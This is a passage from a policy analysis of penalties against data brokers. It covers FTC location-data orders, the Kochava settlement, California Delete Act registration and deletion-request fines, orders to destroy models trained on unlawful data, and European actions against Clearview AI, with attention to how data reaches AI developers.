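| InMarket | January 2024 | Collected locations through its own apps and code in some 300 others without proper consent, then sorted people into almost 2,000 advertising segments |
| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel | December 2024 | Sold sensitive location data and used data without verifying that people had consented |
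| Mobilewalla | December 2024 | Kept personal data from advertising auctions, including auctions it had not won |

None of the brokers in these five cases paid the FTC a penalty. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 made it harder to recover money for consumers. The agency therefore restricted what the brokers could do. InMarket, for example, may not sell precise location data, and Mobilewalla may not collect data from advertising auctions except to take part in them.

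The four earlier settlements also required the brokers to delete old location data and the products they had made from it, including models and algorithms, with exceptions such as data that people had consented to share. The duty covered only what the broker held, so it did not apply to models that customers had trained on the data. Gravy Analytics also had to tell customers from the previous three years that the FTC required the old data to be deleted or made non-sensitive.

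### Kochava's duties to trace its data

The Kochava settlement became binding on 25 June 2026, when Judge Winmill signed the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). It binds Kochava and Collective Data Solutions (CDS), the subsidiary that took over its broker business, for ten years. Several of its terms would help to trace data:

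- **Suppliers.** CDS must check that people consented to the collection and sale of their location data, within 30 days of a new supply agreement and then every year. It must stop using data if it can't confirm consent.
- **Buyers.** The companies had until 23 September 2026 to send a copy of the order to customers who had received precise location data in the past two years. If they find that a buyer has passed data on in breach of its contract, they must report this to the FTC within 30 days.
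- **People in the data.** CDS must let people ask who received location data. Alternatively, it can offer to pass their deletion requests on to every recipient and report back within 90 days.

The companies also may not sell data showing visits to medical facilities, places of worship, schools, shelters or military sites that appear on a list CDS must keep up to date. The exception requires that the person consented, has a direct relationship with the company and requested the service, but brokers rarely have such a relationship.

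Suppose CDS had bought Denise's records from her weather app. It could no longer sell the ones that place her at a hospital most weekdays. If CDS had already sold her data to an AI developer, she could find that out by asking CDS for the names of recipients, which California's registry never lists. But CDS could avoid naming the developer by offering to forward deletion requests instead. It would then have to tell the developer to honour her request, but would report that the data had been deleted only if the developer confirmed it.

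The Kochava order's definition of precise location data also leaves out data used to prevent fraud or protect security, so an AI developer that bought data for a fraud-detection model might not count as a recipient. Kochava only has to de-identify its old data or make it non-sensitive. It must tell recent buyers about this requirement, but the order does not bind them. The order also has no clause on models.

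The FTC may have accepted weaker terms to end a long lawsuit, or its priorities may have changed. When it settled with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in 2024, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the charges over selling location data without proper consent, but disagreed that sorting people into sensitive categories was unfair in itself. He became the FTC's chairman the next month. A commission that shares his view has less reason to act against a broker's models if the data behind them was obtained properly.

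People whose data Kochava sold had also brought a class action. In November 2025, Winmill approved a settlement that required Kochava to change its practices but left people free to seek damages later, according to MediaPost's *Kochava Privacy Settlement Granted Final Approval*.

### The withdrawn credit rule and the ban on foreign sales

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule that would have restricted sales to model developers much more than any of these settlements did. The rule would have applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to any broker that sold people's credit histories, credit scores, debt payments or income, whatever the buyer wanted the data for.

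Model training is not among the purposes the act allows, so a broker generally could not have sold an estimate of Denise's income to a model developer without her written permission. The proposal would also have restricted sales of the names, addresses and social security numbers that credit bureaus hold. Companies that use these details to check identities warned that the restriction would make fraud easier.

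The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that new rules were not necessary or appropriate at the time.

Congress has passed one law aimed specifically at brokers, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act. Since June 2024 it has barred them from providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies that those countries control. A company can count as controlled if someone based in one of the four countries owns 20% of it. A broker can violate the act by selling one person's record, while the Justice Department's bulk-data rule applies only above certain quantities.

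The law would cover a broker that sold Americans' health or location data to a Chinese AI developer. The FTC enforces it and can seek more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first offence. The FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers in February 2026 but does not appear to have brought a case.

Nine brokers in California's registry reported selling both to foreign actors and to AI developers, though Clay and Warmly later denied the foreign sales. The FTC could ask the other seven whether any buyer was both a foreign actor and an AI developer.

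### California's fines for failing to register

CalPrivacy began a sweep for unregistered brokers in October 2024. By 17 November 2026 it had brought 17 enforcement actions against brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). A strike force it set up in November 2025 handled several of them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) sets out the penalty for failing to register. A broker owes $200 for each day, plus the registration fees it should have paid and the agency's reasonable costs. Dividing a fine by 200 therefore gives the number of days:

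| Broker | Date of decision | Fine | Days at $200 | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 30 December 2025 | $62,600 | 313 | Adopt procedures to register on time |
| Datamasters | 30 December 2025 | $45,000 | 225 | Stop selling Californians' data |
| Cybba | 10 August 2026 | $52,400 | 262 | Use DROP and publish counts of privacy requests |
| SalesIntel | 27 August 2026 | $36,400 | 182 | Use DROP and publish counts of privacy requests |

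S&P Global, a financial data company, was unregistered from 1 February to 10 December 2025, or 313 days, according to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of S&P Global Inc* (2025). It had tried to register and believed it had succeeded. Cybba was unregistered from 1 February to 20 October 2025, or 262 days, according to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Cybba, Inc* (2026).

The formula does not depend on what a broker sold. National Law Review's *CPPA Enforces against Two Data Brokers for Failing to Register* (2026) reports that Datamasters traded lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. It turned down some requests for Californians' data but filled orders for nationwide lists without removing Californians. Datamasters was fined less than S&P Global, whose offence was an incomplete form.

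The ban on selling Californians' data was a much more serious penalty for Datamasters than the fine. CalPrivacy said the ban would "effectively remove" the company from the state's market, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register*. Datamasters did not have to retrieve the lists it had already sold.

Cybba, a Boston company that sells advertising audiences, is more relevant to AI because it builds models in a loose sense. It uses email lists and home addresses to find people who resemble a client's customers. The order against it requires it to register and process deletion requests, but not to delete anything it built while unregistered.

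SalesIntel offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, according to CalPrivacy (2026). One of its products identifies people who visit a company's website. These contacts would be useful to an AI sales assistant, but the announcement does not list SalesIntel's customers.

Earlier fines were similar in size. In December 2024 the advertising company Infillion agreed to pay $54,200 and The Data Group $46,600, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *'Tis the Season*. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency fines marketing firm* (2025) reports that ROR Partners, a Nevada marketing firm, owed $56,600 in fines and overdue fees. The 2025 registration fee was $6,600, so the fine was probably $50,000, or 250 days at $200 a day.

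A fine also does little if the broker cannot pay it. National Public Data filed for bankruptcy after a breach that reportedly exposed 2.9 billion records, including social security numbers. The CPPA sought a $46,000 fine from the company for registering 230 days late, first in the bankruptcy court and then, after the court dismissed the petition, in its own action (CPPA, 2025).

CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists three orders dated 24 June 2026, naming D/R Decision Resources, Clarivate Analytics and WINR Data. These are probably the three cases over inaccurate registrations that became public in July. CalPrivacy treated D/R's false answer about foreign sales as a failure to register, and could presumably treat a false answer about AI developers the same way.

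### LocateSmarter and the larger fines under the CCPA

In August 2026 CalPrivacy fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, $116,490. CalPrivacy (2026) calls it the first case against a broker under the CCPA, and the first to combine that law with the Delete Act. LocateSmarter sold names, social security numbers, employment details and inferences such as whether someone was "litigious". It also required people to provide the last four digits of their social security number to opt out.

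Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* reports that the CCPA part of the fine was $79,890, exactly 30 times the $2,663 maximum for a single violation that was not intentional and did not involve children. The agency therefore probably counted 30 violations, which fits its statement that only a handful of people had asked to opt out. The remaining $36,600 equals 183 days at $200 a day, or 153 days if it includes the $6,000 registration fee.

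The CCPA part alone was larger than any of the registration fines above, although it concerned very few people. The Irvine and Stanford audits suggest that many brokers make similar demands, so CalPrivacy could bring more cases like this one. But its largest fines have gone to first parties. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million in November 2026 for failing to honour opt-outs, and FedEx $2.975 million for other CCPA violations. If the 17 actions against brokers averaged $50,000, they would come to $850,000, just over half of what Hertz agreed to pay.

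### What ignored deletion requests could cost

The penalty for ignoring deletion requests could be much larger. Under SB 361, a broker owes $200 "for each deletion request for each day" that it fails to delete data as the law requires. A broker can't delete data it doesn't hold, so the fine should apply only to requests that match its records.

Suppose a broker downloaded the deletion lists on 1 August 2026, found ten matches and ignored them. It had until 15 September to delete the data. By 6 December it would be 82 days late:

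10 requests × $200 × 82 days = $164,000

This is more than LocateSmarter's total fine. If the broker held records on 1% of the 325,000 people who had signed up by July, it would have ignored 3,250 requests, and the same formula would give $53.3 million. CalPrivacy reported that more than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, so a large broker could face a much larger fine.

The statute sets no maximum, but both the federal and California constitutions forbid excessive fines. A court would probably reduce a $53 million fine on a small company, and the agency would probably settle for less. None of CalPrivacy's announced cases up to mid-November involved an ignored DROP request, so nobody yet knows how the agency will apply the formula.

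The penalty also covers brokers that should have registered but did not, so a broker that stays off the registry to avoid DROP is liable for every matching deletion request it never collected. This liability should worry unregistered brokers much more than the fine for failing to register.

### Texas and other states

Other states' registration penalties are smaller. Texas, Oregon and Vermont each capped the penalty for failing to register at $10,000 a year when they wrote their broker laws, so a company that ignored all three laws could owe up to $30,000 a year.

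In June 2024 the Texas attorney general sent warning letters to more than 100 companies that seemed to have missed the deadline to register as data brokers. In January 2025 the state sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over driving data. It alleged that Arity had paid app developers to include its tracking code, gathered data on more than 45 million Americans and sold the data to insurers. The suit relies on the state's broker law, but also on its privacy and insurance laws, which allow much larger penalties.

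Texas alleges that personal data went from an app through a broker to an insurer, much like the data from General Motors' cars. Both cases show that investigators can trace personal data through several companies when they have access to the contracts. Nobody appears to have done this for a generative AI developer.

### Orders to destroy models

A company that deletes unlawfully obtained data but keeps a model trained on it keeps much of the benefit. Since 2019, the FTC has therefore required some companies to destroy the models too. Lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because disgorgement means giving up the gains from wrongdoing.

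| Company | Date | What it did | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | December 2019 | Used a deceptive personality quiz to collect Facebook data for voter profiling | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| Everalbum | January 2021 | Trained face recognition on customers' photos without proper consent | The photos of people who had closed their accounts, face data obtained without consent, and models trained on users' photos |
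| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | March 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any models built from it |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any models built from them, including those held by other companies |

WW also paid $1.5 million, because the law on children's data allows penalties for a first offence. The other three orders carried no fine.

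The FTC has used the remedy in one case that closely resembles data brokerage. The antivirus company Avast collected its users' browsing histories, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 companies. In February 2024 the FTC announced a settlement requiring Avast to pay $16.5 million and delete the browsing data it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. As with X-Mode, the order did not require the buyers to destroy the models they had built.

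The Rite Aid order is the most useful precedent for tracing data because it required the company to tell outside firms to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. A similar order could require a broker to tell a model developer to destroy a model trained on the broker's data. But the developer would not be a party to the order and could refuse. The FTC would need a separate case to compel the developer, showing that it had also broken the law, for example by buying data that it knew had been collected deceptively.

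### Whether anyone could check the deletions

The FTC relied mostly on the companies' own statements as evidence that they had destroyed their models. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records and interview staff if it suspects a lie, and a false statement could lead to prosecution. But no outsider could examine the destroyed models or look for remaining copies.

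The Cambridge Analytica case shows how weak an order to delete models can be. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not contest the FTC's case, so no working business was left to carry out the order when it became final. British investigators had seized some of its equipment, but nobody could be sure that every copy of its models was gone.

Everalbum's order probably did more, because the company was still selling face recognition under the name Paravision. It said it had already released a newer model that was not trained on its customers' photos. The FTC could test this claim by examining the newer model's training records. It would be much easier to show that the newer model had not been trained on the photos than to show that every copy of the old one had been deleted.

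Regulators could make it easier to check that a company has deleted its models. An order could require the company to list every model derived from the data in question, including smaller models trained on the first one's answers, and to hand over hashes of the model files before deleting them. An inspector could then search the company's storage for matching files. This would catch forgotten copies, but someone could hide a model by slightly changing one of its parameters, which would give the file a different hash.

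None of these orders concerned a model as large as those behind today's leading chatbots. Everalbum and WW could replace their models fairly cheaply, but a large language model is far more expensive to retrain, and most of its training data may be lawful. The companies agreed to the remedy or did not contest it, so the FTC has not had to defend it in a contested court case.

A developer could reasonably argue that destroying a general-purpose model over one broker's file would be disproportionate. The FTC could answer that a company should not keep the benefit of unlawful data just because it mixed that data with other material. The compromise suggested for deletion requests would also work here. Developers would delete small models that depend heavily on the file and leave the file out of a large model's next training run.

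### European orders over scraped faces

European regulators have tried to make Clearview AI, an American company, delete the faces it scraped from the web. Clearview has copied billions of photos from websites and social media. Its software computes a numerical template for each face, and police forces upload a photo to search for matches.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
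| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data about people in Italy and stop collecting it |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Delete data about UK residents and stop collecting it |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data about people in Greece and stop collecting it |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Delete data about people in France within two months and stop collecting it |
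| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The company has no office in the EU and argues that European data protection law does not apply to it. It does not appear to have paid the EU fines. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the penalty in 2023 because it found that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

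Clearview also says that it cannot tell from a photo whether someone lives in France. This is probably true of many photos, which makes it hard to delete the photos of one country's residents from a scraped collection. But a company that cannot tell whose data it holds has a weak claim to keep all of it. Clearview could at least delete photos from websites that serve mainly French users.

The European orders covered photos and templates, but did not specifically require Clearview to destroy the neural network that turns a photo into a template. The network would still work if the company deleted every French face from its database. EU regulators can order a company to erase a model, but they would need a way to enforce the order against a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

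### The closest cases to generative AI

The closest case to a broker selling training data involves the dating site OkCupid. The transfer became public because Matt Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that Clarifai had built a database of faces from OkCupid users' photos. Clarifai got access because some of OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The FTC investigated, and in 2022 it asked a court to make OkCupid's owner, Match Group, hand over documents. The case traces personal data from its source to a named AI developer, but OkCupid collected the photos from its own users and was not a broker, and Clarifai was building image recognition.

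Several things may explain why nobody has brought a case about generative AI. Selling data to an AI developer is usually legal, so the sale gives investigators no reason to open a case. Most of CalPrivacy's cases concern a broker's failure to register, which the agency can prove without looking at the broker's customers. The Cybba and S&P Global orders do not list who bought the companies' data. Investigators may know more than they have published, since settlements often leave out such details.

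CalPrivacy could fill part of this gap without a new law. In settlements, it could require brokers to list every generative AI developer they supplied, with the dates and datasets, and to send those developers a notice like the one Kochava had to send its buyers. The agency could then ask the developers what they had done with the data. A few such settlements would provide firmer evidence about sales to AI developers than the registry's yes-or-no answers do.

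### Whether the penalties deter

For a broker that weighs only the fine against the fee, staying unregistered can make financial sense. Registration cost $6,000 in 2026, the same as 30 days of fines. A broker that hid for a full year and got caught would owe $73,000 in fines plus the $6,000 fee. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, hiding costs less on average when:

*p* × $79,000 < $6,000, or *p* < 7.6%

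CalPrivacy brought 17 actions against brokers in about two years, or roughly eight a year. If 100 brokers were missing from the registry, each would have had about an 8% chance of facing an action in a given year, which is close to the break-even point. The true number of missing brokers is unknown, and this calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the cost of obeying the law after registering.

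CalPrivacy's decision to raise the registration fee to $9,500 gives brokers more reason not to register, because the daily fine has stayed at $200. The chance of being caught at which a broker would break even by not registering rises to about 11.5%. The legislature could correct this by linking the fine to the fee or to the number of people in the broker's files.

A fixed fine is also small for a large company. S&P Global had revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2024, so it earned the amount of its fine in a little over two minutes. The company had meant to register and did so promptly when investigators contacted it, so the size of the fine mattered little, but it would matter if a company that large had a commercial reason to stay off the registry or to deny selling to AI developers.

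There is some evidence that enforcement works. The registry grew from about 530 brokers in September 2025 to more than 650 a year later, while the strike force was active, and SalesIntel and Cybba both had to start using DROP. But the arrival of DROP, the publicity around it, and companies that became brokers during that time may explain some of the growth. The penalty for ignoring deletion requests should be a much stronger deterrent, if CalPrivacy imposes it.

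These penalties do little to deter buyers. A model developer that buys from an unregistered broker does not violate the Delete Act, and the FTC's location orders bind the sellers. New Jersey's ban on sales of sensitive data also punishes brokers and the companies that supply them. A developer therefore risks little by not asking where a file came from, unless it knows enough about the broker's conduct to be liable itself.

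An order to delete a model would change that calculation because the developer could lose the model itself. If the model cost $50 million, spending $100,000 to check a supplier's records would be justified as long as the checks cut the chance of such an order by more than 0.2 percentage points. Regulators would not need to order deletion often, but developers would have to believe that investigators could find the file.
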